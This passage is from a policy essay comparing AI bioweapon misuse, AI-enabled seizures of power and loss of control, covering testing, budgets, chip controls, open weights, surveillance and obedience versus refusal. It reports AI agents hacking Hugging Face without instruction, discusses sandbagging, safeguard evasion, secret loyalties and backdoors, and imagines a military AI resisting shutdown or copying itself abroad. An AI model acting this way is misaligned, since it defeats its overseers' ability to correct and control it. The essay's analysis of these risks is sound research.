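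The European code also relies on testing. Testers must have relevant expertise and enough time (the code suggests at least 20 working days in most cases), and they must draw out at least as much of a model's ability as a likely attacker could. Nobody can design a comparable test for a coup, because its success would depend largely on soldiers, judges and voters, and a test of the model alone would leave them out.

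Testers assess the risk of an epidemic by measuring a step towards one, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and then argue about how much that step matters. They could test whether models help people seize power in the same way. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has advised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates AI models, to choose its biological tests by starting with the worst outcomes, working out which capabilities contribute to them, and only then writing evaluations. If testers started with a coup, they might test whether a model will rank army officers by loyalty or carry out a plainly illegal order.

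Such tests would have a serious weakness, because a government that controls the model could train the refusals away after testing. They would be more useful for models that many customers share and for detecting a loyalty that a developer wants to hide from its customers.

Official texts include loss of control, but under looser rules, because it is harder to test than biological knowledge. OpenAI puts autonomous replication, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and the evasion of safeguards in a separate group of "research categories", because it does not yet understand these dangers or how to measure them well enough. According to the critical post, only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

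OpenAI's treatment of manipulation also suggests that measurability alone does not determine which risks a company tracks. The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the tracked risks. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes divided experts and that some welcomed the clearer categories. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risks. Yet the Frontier Governance Framework has tiers for harmful manipulation, because the European code covers it. If regulators listed secret loyalties, companies would presumably find a way to assess them too, though the first assessments might be crude.

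### Agencies that already exist

Governments worried about biological weapons long before they worried about AI. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans developing and stockpiling them, has been in force since 1975. Britain published its first Biological Security Strategy in 2018 and replaced it in 2023, and the UK government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026) list reducing the risk of AI-assisted weapons among the newer strategy's achievements. Britain is investing about £1 billion in a network of laboratories, according to the UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*. An official who learns that chatbots might help terrorists make a pathogen can therefore take the problem to colleagues who already work on biosecurity.

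The AI Biosecurity Lab, which Britain announced in October 2026, grew out of this. It will be an independent non-profit organisation, with Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research as partners. The government will provide £100 million. According to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, OpenAI has promised another £100 million in computing and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support.

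Despite its name, the lab will first use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments, rather than try to stop AI models from helping attackers. These defences also work against natural outbreaks, so the lab is easy to justify even to someone who doubts that AI helps terrorists much.

The same announcement included £65 million for monitoring disease and developing countermeasures, £130 million for cyber defence and an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The article lists no separate funding for alignment research. The closest item is the institute's £120 million, which also has to pay for testing models for other dangers. Including the £100 million for the lab, new public money for biosecurity comes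 to £165 million, more than the institute's entire increase.

These amounts do not show how the government ranks the risks. The institute already had a budget, and disease surveillance and vaccine development may cost more than alignment research. The companies' £200 million is also hard to compare with cash, because credits buy only the donor's products, at prices the donor sets, and cost the donor less than their face value if it has spare computing power.

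The package fits Britain's approach of setting up bodies outside its departments to deal with different aspects of AI, which Reid (2026) describes in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (the headline misprints pounds as euros). Another such body, the AI Economics Institute, will study the effects on the economy. A body with one subject can hire specialists in it, and a vaccine expert does not need to know how to look for deception inside a model. Google divides the work similarly. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs run a "bioresilience" programme with more than 15 outside partnerships, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*, while DeepMind's work on misalignment calls for other skills.

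Existing institutions explain the budgets for these risks better than they explain which risks appear on lists of AI risks. Courts, parliaments and election authorities exist partly to stop people from seizing power, and they are far older than biosecurity agencies. If having an institution were enough to put a risk on these lists, the seizure of power would be near the top.

Lawmakers might argue that they leave AI-enabled authoritarianism out of AI laws because constitutions already deal with it. That is reasonable where constitutional law is adequate, but less convincing for practices that AI makes newly dangerous, such as recording every conversation in public places, which Amodei thinks the US Constitution probably permits.

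No older institution covered loss of control, and the new ones started small. The chairs of the European code endorsed a proposal to expand the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people. They admired the British institute for hiring leading experts even though it has no regulation to enforce.

### When the evidence arrived

The lists may reflect the order in which the evidence appeared. By early 2025, a model was outscoring most virologists on troubleshooting questions. In 2023, Hadshar knew of no public example of misaligned power-seeking, and the Hugging Face intrusion happened only in July 2026. When Forethought wrote about hidden loyalties, the evidence that anyone could put one in a prominent model was even weaker.

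The dates do not fit, however, because officials took up loss of control before the most serious incidents. Britain made it one of the two main subjects of its 2023 summit, the European code included it in July 2025, and California followed that September. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cited the European and Californian texts and a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal as signs of growing official attention.

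Lawmakers acted despite considerable disagreement. The House of Lords Library notes that experts dispute when, if ever, AI systems that actively undermine human control will become a significant risk. Apollo Research says that policymakers had no shared, practical definition of what they were trying to prevent. The European code, which invokes the precautionary principle, does not require complete scientific evidence before developers assess a risk.

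Evidence about repression was already available. In 2023, Beraja and his colleagues published their study of facial recognition in China, which examined real police forces and protests, whereas most of the evidence for loss of control still came from laboratory experiments. Lawmakers writing about frontier models ignored the study, perhaps because it did not concern those models. But if precaution justified including loss of control before anyone had seen a serious case, it could also have justified including coups.

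### Rules against a government's own abuses

Governments may also handle the risks separately because they seldom write rules against their own abuse of power. Some of the official wording is consistent with this. The California and New York laws both exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. At the 2023 summit, Britain spoke of misuse by non-state actors, which left out misuse by governments.

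Each has a more innocent possible explanation. American states have little power to regulate what the federal government does, so the exclusion may be there to avoid legal challenges that the states would lose. It also covers only "lawful" conduct, so a coup would not be exempt. The exclusion matters more for surveillance that is legal but dangerous, and in cases where officials decide for themselves whether their conduct is lawful, as in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Britain may have wanted to avoid an argument with China at the summit, as Frank suggested.

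Governments do also restrict themselves. The Fourth Amendment limits searches by the state, and several senators proposed limits on military AI in 2026. The AI Act bans social scoring by public authorities and companies, although it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These examples suggest a narrower version of the explanation, that a president is unlikely to propose limits on his or her own power even if a legislature may be willing to impose them. The summit's agenda and the White House accord both came from the executive branch.

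The same reasoning applies to companies. OpenAI's frameworks have categories for what terrorists and misaligned models might do, but none for what OpenAI's own leaders might do. Independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting of the code that does mention senior management as a possible threat.

This seems the best explanation for why official texts overlook even the parts of the risk that developers could address, such as secret loyalties, but it is also the hardest to confirm. The history of the European code shows that fundamental rights were dropped from the list, but not why. The drafters may have thought that other European laws protected those rights well enough.

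### After the incidents of 2026

The main laws already covered loss of control before the 2026 incidents, but the incidents may have changed what the White House was prepared to endorse. In June, before the attack on Hugging Face, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, apparently because of cybersecurity risks, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The September accord also covers models that misbehave without being told to.

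The companies agreed to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models and to make sure the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In July, OpenAI's agents had done almost exactly what the second commitment is meant to prevent.

The accord has four layers. Each company runs internal controls, and an internal team checks that they work. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to develop standards, and the text says that laws might "codify these steps" later, but for now nothing compels a company to keep its promise.

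The controls are supposed to ensure that the technology "behaves as intended". That is the right test for misalignment, but a model that the company's chief executive has made loyal to himself would pass it, because it behaves as he intended. The independent board committee might still hinder him, especially if the auditors report to it directly, but the accord does not ask the auditors to look for such loyalty.

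A wider federal review may follow. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy across the government and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the start of February 2027.

So far, loss of control has risen on official agendas mostly as a kind of hacking. This is understandable, since the agents did hack, and governments have cybersecurity agencies that know how to respond. But state law may not require a developer to report even an incident like the one in July. California and New York count a loss of control as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report, only if it causes death or bodily injury. If nobody is hurt and the damage is far below $1 billion, the developer would probably have to report the incident only if the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls. The deception must also have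 happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and have shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

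## Measures that reduce one risk and raise another

Some of the hardest decisions in AI policy reduce one risk and raise another. Amodei mentions several in his January essay. Building AI carefully takes time, and democracies may have little to spare if they are to stay ahead of autocracies. A democratic government that uses AI against foreign autocracies can also use it against its own citizens. A country that overreacts to the threat of bioterrorism could become a surveillance state.

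The table gives the likely effects of the main choices. Experts disagree about many of them, and some depend on who holds power.

| Choice | Biological misuse | Seizure of power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI development | More time for safeguards and vaccines | An autocracy may catch up | More time for alignment research |
| Denying chips to China | Little direct effect | A weaker Chinese state, a stronger American one | Helps only if companies use the lead for caution |
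| Cooperating with autocracies | Shared warnings and rules | Rulers may gain more reliable AI | Shared warnings and possibly limits |
| One central project | Fewer models to guard | Far more power in a few hands | Less racing at home, but fewer independent checks |
| Releasing model weights | Anyone can remove the safeguards | Less dependence on a few companies | More outside research, but no way to recall a bad model |
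| Mass surveillance | Might catch an attacker in time | A ready tool of repression | Little direct benefit |
| Strict obedience to whoever is in charge | Depends on who is in charge | A workforce for a coup | Systems stay correctable |

### Slowing down while a rival catches up

In January, Amodei thought it was unrealistic to stop AI development or even slow it substantially. He argued that if one company held back, others would build the same systems nearly as fast, and that autocracies would carry on even if every company in the democracies held back. He saw no way to enforce an agreement with the autocracies.

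But he did think the democracies could slow down slightly. The United States and its allies would refuse to sell China advanced chips and the machines that make them, which he considers the biggest bottleneck to powerful AI. This would hold China back for a few years, until it could make enough good chips of its own. The democracies could then use part of their lead to build AI more carefully and still finish comfortably ahead.

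Export controls would make both an AI-powered autocracy and a loss of control less likely. They would do little to prevent bioterrorism, though they might delay a Chinese company's free release of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

The argument depends on companies using the lead for caution. Export controls slow China, but they don't oblige any American company to slow down, and American companies are racing one another. Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and said it would not pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that pauses alone may only help less careful competitors, but a company in a close race can nearly always say that its lead is too small.

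By September, Amodei (2026) wanted to go further, and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He also thought researchers could now make better use of extra time than in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or act coherently in the world. He compared studying those models to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models were capable enough to learn from, and he thought an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

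He calls this "pacing". Each company could continue training but would take enough time to align and safeguard its models, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check that it had done so. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and finally democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with autocracies. Anthropic has committed to admitting the evaluators.

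In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the signatories he had talked to did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later if they had to.

Leavy (2026) makes the obvious objection in the title of a piece, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Exame's *A 'guerra fria da IA'* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the plan on similar grounds, saying that America was ahead and that whoever wins in AI wins. According to the same article, Amodei called China's possible refusal to slow down the "hardest dilemma" of his proposal.

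ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* tries to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to the research group Epoch. The article adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. American companies also have about 16 times as much computing power, and IFP estimates that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead seems to be smaller largely because of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. IFP puts the benefit to China at about 6.5 months.

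Being second also lets Chinese companies adopt methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after it first goes on sale. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If American companies slow down, Chinese companies lose some of these advantages.

The effect of a slowdown depends on how companies carry it out. If American companies hold each new model back for an extra six months of safety tests, Chinese companies also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the real gap may hardly change. If American companies instead limit the computing power they use, or the use of AI to automate AI research, they give up some of their lead. ChinaTalk argues that they would probably not lose all of it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power. Even a large cut in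 computing power can therefore set a company back less than one would expect.

These estimates weaken Leavy's objection only slightly. A lead of seven to nine months is shorter than the year or two Amodei wants, and there is little evidence on distillation. American companies have also started hiding their models' full reasoning from users. If this works as well as Anthropic's early figures suggest, Chinese companies already gain less from distillation, so a slowdown would deprive them of less.

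Delaying a model's release protects the public from bioterrorists, who generally need access to a model to misuse it. It does much less to prevent loss of control, because a company can keep building and running more capable models in private. According to Fortune, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased research system. Delaying releases without slowing development best preserves America's lead over China, but it leaves most of the risk of losing control in place.

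### Objections to the chip controls

Some critics doubt that a Chinese lead would be as dangerous as Amodei thinks. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those factors irrelevant.

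The best reason for racing to lead in AI is also a reason for caution. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for keeping America ahead, names repression on an unprecedented scale as one of two main dangers, and this would not require China to conquer anyone. That is a better reason to worry about Chinese AI than to expect chip controls to prevent repression. China was already using facial recognition against protesters in the 2010s. The controls might keep its police from getting a model that can interpret millions of conversations, but they would not remove the cameras already in use.

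The controls may also make China less willing to cooperate. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, pointed out in the Global Times that Amodei expects to need China's cooperation eventually but wants to restrict its chips, computing power and models in the meantime. This is a fair point, although the Global Times is a state newspaper and had its own reasons for printing it.

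*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It recommends that the United States use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. But for chip controls to serve as a threat, the United States has to be willing to lift them when China agrees. Amodei would refuse to sell China chips even if powerful AI were much further away, because he thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does. Under his policy, the controls gain time, but the United States can't offer to lift them in exchange for Chinese restraint.

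Amodei's second essay on pacing, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, returns to the subject of China. Amodei argues that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He asks Congress to pass three bills on chips, and wants any federal AI law to include a speed limit that would stop AI from fully taking over its own development. Mowshowitz supports the chip bills, from what he knows of them, but thinks Anthropic is part of the problem because it is racing to build superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages others to race too.

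### Working with governments that are themselves a threat

The Toda Peace Institute, a research organisation, criticises Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies on the grounds that some AI risks threaten people whatever side their government is on. Even a dictator has reason to fear a biological weapon made with the help of a frontier model, or a catastrophic loss of control. The institute adds that a closed group of countries will struggle to verify what others are doing or to persuade them that its rules are legitimate.

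In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". IFP wants the US to use the talks to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capabilities, and to prepare ways for each side to verify what the other is doing. Trump had rejected a slowdown less than two weeks before the summit, so an early agreement to limit the pace of development seems unlikely.

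The incident channel could still be useful. Suppose the agents that broke into Hugging Face had broken into a Chinese ministry instead. Beijing might well have mistaken this for an American attack, and a quick call explaining that a company had lost control of its test could have prevented retaliation. But a government that had attacked could make the same call and blame a rogue AI. The channel would work better if both sides had agreed beforehand on what evidence to hand over, such as records of the agents' actions.

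A ruler gives up little by cooperating against bioterrorism, but cooperation is much more awkward when the other side fears that ruler. Alignment methods are as useful to a dictator as to a democracy, so if American researchers share their best ones with China, they may reduce the chance of a catastrophe but also strengthen the Chinese state.

One could answer that a ruler has strong reasons to develop such methods himself, and that an unreliable Chinese superintelligence would also endanger Americans. This seems right for basic precautions, such as isolating a test from the internet, but less convincing for methods that would remove the main obstacle to running a secret police force on AI. Negotiators could start with warnings, incident records and the monitoring of large data centres, which help with shared dangers without giving a government much new power over its citizens.

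Talks like these are also unlikely to deal with repression, because both governments have to accept the agenda and neither will easily accept one that treats its own conduct as the danger. Diplomats would probably have to pursue the international taboo Amodei proposes on the worst uses of AI separately, with less hope that autocracies will join.

A stricter agreement would involve larger trade-offs. Some researchers have proposed a treaty to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They concede that the treaty would create some routes to authoritarian rule and that inspections might expose sensitive information, but they think authoritarianism is more likely on the present course.

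### One central project or several

If competition makes AI companies careless, a government could merge them into a single national project. The project would have no domestic competitor, so it could stop development when a test went badly. It could also keep all its best models in the same secure facility.

Part of the security argument for a single project is that thieves would have fewer targets. Suppose five companies have similar models and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. For a single project as well protected as one of these companies, the chance would be 10%. The lower risk would help against terrorists who wanted a stolen model with its safeguards removed, and against foreign governments.

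The 10% estimate is too optimistic, because after a merger, spies who now divide their efforts among five targets would all focus on one. But a government could afford better guards and stricter vetting than most companies, so it seems plausible that a merger would make theft less likely overall.

When the threat comes from a project's own leaders, having five projects instead of one makes an attempt to build a secret loyalty into a model more likely, because more leaders could try it. The attempt is also much more likely to fail, because the other four projects would have systems of similar strength. The leader of a single project would have no such rivals, as was the case for Dr Reeves in Forethought's story of Project Prometheus.

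A merger's effect on loss of control is less clear than its supporters suggest. The merger would end the race between American companies but could easily speed up the race with China. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Because that project built the atomic bomb, Chinese officials would probably take the comparison as a sign that the United States wants AGI for military advantage. A single project would also rely more heavily on one team's judgement. Researchers elsewhere would have less chance to notice its mistakes, and if its alignment method had a flaw, every copy of its models would probably share it.

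Amodei's plan is meant to provide some of the benefits of a merger while keeping the companies separate. They would accept common standards and limits on speed. He says some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes how such limits might work. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety, and auditors with extensive access would check that they did. The government would measure the models' capabilities and adjust the minimum. Because auditors could not easily tell safety research from work that makes models more capable, companies would have to publish all the code and results from the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company would then have little reason to pass off ordinary product development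 as safety research, since its competitors could read it. Publication might help Chinese companies follow US companies more closely, though that could be a benefit if they mostly copied safety research.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position would benefit from rules that made it hard for others to catch up. This objection is strong against an agreement that the companies write themselves, but weaker against limits that a legislature sets and independent auditors enforce. But letting a government decide how fast each company may develop AI gives it considerable power over all of them. The limits would need to be public and apply equally, so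 that officials could not use them to punish a company for criticising the president.

### Releasing a model's weights

Once a developer releases a model's weights, small companies, universities and foreign governments can run the model themselves. The developer loses much of its power over the model, because it can no longer raise the price, cut off a critic or quietly change how the model behaves. If the main danger is that a few executives have exclusive access to the best AI, releasing the weights addresses it directly.

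Releasing a model's weights openly is close to the worst option for preventing bioweapons misuse, because the developer cannot keep its safeguards in place and cannot undo the release if researchers discover a year later that the model is more dangerous than anyone thought.

Releasing a model's weights openly has mixed effects on the risk of loss of control. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings without the developer's permission, and they may find problems that the developer missed or chose not to disclose. But if the model turns out to be badly misaligned, nobody can switch off all the copies, whereas a developer that had kept the weights private could at least try.

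Supporters of open release can point out that novices gained rather little from AI in the 2025 laboratory trial, and that a few powerful companies are already a visible danger. They might add that someone will eventually steal or reproduce the weights anyway, so keeping them secret only affects who gets them first. These are reasonable arguments about the open models of that time. They get weaker as models improve, because the safety of releasing one model today isn't evidence that its successor will be safe to release.

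Open release distributes a model but not the computers that run it, which weakens the claim that it spreads power. A terrorist needs only one working copy, but citizens would need many to defend themselves against a government running a million. An autocracy with large data centres would gain more from the release than a human-rights group with a few servers. The release would also supply a model to any undemocratic government that had seized the data centres in its territory.

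Openness can still help counter concentrated power. It is probably most useful to companies, universities and smaller democracies that have some computing power but cannot afford to train a frontier model. It could let them check leading developers' claims about their systems, and let a government keep its own services running if a foreign company cut it off.

Developers can also try to keep the benefits while removing the most dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered material relevant to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to put the knowledge back through further training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens (pieces of text) without losing their general abilities. But, as with any filtered model, they could still use dangerous information that someone put in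 the prompt.

A developer could also delay releasing a model until the frontier has moved on and the government has had time to improve DNA screening. By then the model would be too weak to offset the power of the newest one, but it would still keep ordinary users from depending completely on a few suppliers. The length of the delay should depend on the model's biological knowledge rather than its general ability, since a model that is excellent at law but bad at virology poses little risk of an epidemic.

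If American companies keep their weights secret but Chinese companies release theirs, a terrorist can still download a model, so no single country can settle the matter. According to Stan, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to want them restricted.

### Surveillance against bioterrorism

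If anyone with a laptop could make a biological weapon, a government might conclude that it has to monitor all laptop users. The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this idea in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, and none has been a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

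Nick Bostrom gives the example of a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make from common materials. Few people would want to destroy a city, but among billions, somebody would. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, civilisation will at some point almost certainly face devastation unless it leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve their collective problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including destructive ones.

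An easily made plague would be a black ball of this kind. Bostrom imagines an extreme response, a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings in real time and alerts an officer when someone seems to be making a weapon.

He considers something so extreme because stopping most attempts would not be enough. If a million people could cause an epidemic and one in a million of them did so each year, there would be one epidemic a year. Police who stopped 90% of the attempts would reduce this to one every ten years, which is still catastrophic. They would have to stop 99% to reduce it to one a century. Ordinary policing never comes close to that, so the surveillance would have to be almost total.

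Rare crimes are also hard to detect without accusing innocent people. Suppose a country of 300 million has 300 plotters, and an AI system flags 99% of them but only one in a thousand innocent people. It would flag 297 plotters and about 300,000 innocent people, so officers would have to investigate roughly a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Better AI could reduce false alarms, but only by analyzing everyone's private life in more detail.

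The main objection is that a tyrant would want the same surveillance system, because one that can recognise someone planning an attack can also recognise someone planning a protest. A new government could quickly change what it looks for. Bostrom accepts this objection. He offers his vulnerable world hypothesis as a reason for stronger policing and global governance, but does not conclude that their benefits outweigh their dangers. He also admits that merely building such a system is risky, even if its builders never intend to switch it on.

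AI weakens one possible defence of the idea, which is that a tyranny may eventually fall, whereas a civilisation destroyed by a plague may not recover. A ruler with perfect surveillance and obedient drones might never fall, as Amodei fears, so neither disaster can be treated as temporary.

The better response is to question whether so much surveillance is needed. Bostrom's argument depends on a condition that biological weapons do not yet meet. An attacker still needs materials and skill, so the police can watch a few bottlenecks instead of the whole population. A company that screens DNA orders learns who ordered a dangerous sequence but not how the customer votes. If AI and desktop machines eventually remove these bottlenecks, the case for watching people directly will become stronger. People who care about privacy therefore have a good reason to support DNA screening now.

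AI companies already carry out a milder form of surveillance when they monitor conversations for signs of weapons work. Amodei says Anthropic does this in a way that preserves privacy. Such monitoring can help against both terrorists and misaligned agents, but a government could also use the records to find dissidents. Companies could reduce this danger by keeping only the records they need, deleting them quickly, and requiring a court order before they identify anyone.

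Surveillance of people does little to prevent loss of control, because a misaligned model can do damage inside a company's own computers. Monitoring large data centres makes more sense, since it could reveal unauthorised training without recording anyone's private life. A mass surveillance system might even increase the risk, because a misaligned model that broke into it would have data on where everyone was and what they were doing.

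### Obedience and refusal

The last choice is how a model should respond when the person in charge gives it a terrible order. Developers who fear loss of control want a model that lets people correct it, retrain it and shut it down. People who fear a coup want soldiers and officials who sometimes refuse orders, so an AI system that replaces them has to be able to refuse orders while still accepting correction, retraining and shutdown.

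If a model always obeys its legitimate operators, they can stop it whenever something goes wrong. But an operator planning a coup could also use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting people. A model that follows its own judgement might block the coup, but its judgement might be wrong, and its operators might then be unable to correct it. This trade-off is easier to handle for biological weapons, because developers, governments and the public nearly all agree that a model should refuse to help a terrorist.

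Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude tries to let the model refuse to cooperate without letting it resist oversight. Under it, Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that Claude should be able to refuse, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude must also not undermine legitimate efforts to oversee or correct it, so it may object openly and decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist a shutdown.

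In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that developers should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the user orders otherwise. They call an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman". One advantage of their approach is that legislatures and courts decide most of what the agent must refuse, so the developer does not have to work out a political philosophy for it.

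Suppose a president has lost an election and has two weeks left in office. An AI system runs the army's communications and directs its unmanned vehicles. The president orders the system to cut the election commission's telephone lines and surround the parliament with armed vehicles, and says that a secret legal opinion permits this.

An obedient system would carry out the order without any officer having to agree to it. A law-following system should refuse. It can't check the secret opinion, but it can recognize that the order would keep the institutions responsible for transferring power from doing their work. It should also weigh the harm from each possible mistake, since human soldiers could still carry out a lawful order after a delay, but obeying an order for a coup might end constitutional government. The system should therefore ask a court or the legislature to confirm the order, and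 not act on it until one does.

The system should refuse openly, telling the president and the officers on duty that it will not carry out the order. It should not lock the officers out, copy itself to a foreign data centre, or pretend to obey while sending the vehicles somewhere else. If the president and the officers decide to switch it off, it should let them.

A military AI system that had learned to resist shutdown during a coup could also resist when there was no coup. If it misread some messages and concluded that the president was a usurper, operators trying to shut it down would face an army acting on its own judgment about who the government was. They might have no quick way to tell this case from a real coup. Requiring the system to accept shutdown may still seem too weak, since a president attempting a coup could replace it with a more obedient one.

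An AI system that refuses to help with a coup makes the coup harder, even if it doesn't resist being retrained or shut down. A president attempting a coup has to find people who will retrain the system or do its work, and each of them can also refuse. The protection is much better if the president does not control retraining. A law could require the developer, a court and a legislative committee to approve any change to a military model's rules, with a waiting period longer than a president's last weeks in office. Officers could still shut the system down at once, because a shutdown is usually much less dangerous than changing whose orders the system follows.

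Real orders will often be less clear than these cases. Suppose armed rebels really have occupied the parliament, and the president lawfully orders the army to surround it. If an AI system refuses to help, people could die. The appeals court in Washington was concerned about this kind of failure when it upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. Laws can also be vague, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change them before he gives the order. A law-following system would then obey him, while one with the constitution's broader ban on illegitimate power might refuse. In practice, though, the developer would decide what "illegitimate" means.

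How either kind of training would generalise is also somewhat uncertain. A model that learns to refuse presidents may become more willing to refuse its developers in general. Anthropic also worries that a model that has learned only to conform would have no other values to hold it back if it stopped conforming in some situation. Developers will have to test for both problems, and they can't yet predict the result from the training method alone.

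Governments can avoid some of these decisions by keeping fully autonomous weapons out of domestic use. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested a ban on such use, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Forethought had already raised a similar idea. A president willing to ignore an election would probably ignore the ban too, so it would help most if the weapons could not operate inside the country without a key held by someone outside the president's command.

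## Cases that fit more than one category

Richard Ngo thinks researchers should stop dividing AI risks into misuse and misalignment. He made the case in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk that drew on his research at OpenAI and that he offered as a provocation. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems are turning from tools into agents, so misusing one will increasingly mean telling it to go off and do something by itself.
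2. Once the agent has started, its actions look much the same whether a person or the AI formed the harmful intention.
3. Preventing either problem takes much of the same technical work.
4. For governance, what matters more is how large the actor is and what it controls.
5. Researchers and governments should therefore aim most of their work at "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. They usually needn't find out who is in charge of one.

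The categories overlap technically. A company can use much of the same equipment to monitor what its models do and what users ask of them. A deceptive model that behaves well until it sees an opportunity resembles a model with a backdoor (a planted response to some trigger), because certain inputs make both behave completely differently. An AI that makes another AI misbehave by sending it a message is doing what a person does with a jailbreak.

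Ngo points out that a misaligned AI poses different governance problems on a server in the Bahamas, in a product with a million users, and throughout an army. Small coalitions are most dangerous when AI is widely available, and large ones when few people control it. He suspects that Democrats worry more about small coalitions and Republicans about large ones, and he doesn't want the field to split along party lines.

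Shah and colleagues, who sort risks by the defences needed against them, keep the distinction but allow for mixed cases, such as a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it exfiltrate its own weights. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) likewise treats catastrophic misuse, loss of control and concentration of power as families of scenarios that can overlap. Both sides therefore expect mixed cases, and they disagree only about whether knowing where the intention came from would change what anyone should do.

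### People and agents acting together

Suppose an extortionist tells an AI agent to get money out of a chain of hospitals and lets it choose the method. The agent breaks into a supplier he has never heard of and steals patient records. He intended the harm, but the agent chose most of the details. To the supplier, the intrusion would look much like the one at Hugging Face, where nobody had told the agents to attack. Ngo is right about this stage, since the supplier has to remove the intruder whether or not a person intended the harm.

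These similar cases require different measures to prevent another attack. If an extortionist directed the agent, police can arrest him and the developer can close his account, and other copies of the model are no more dangerous than before. If the agent started the attack without being told to, there is nobody to arrest, and every other copy may have the same fault. The developer may have to withdraw the model and retrain it.

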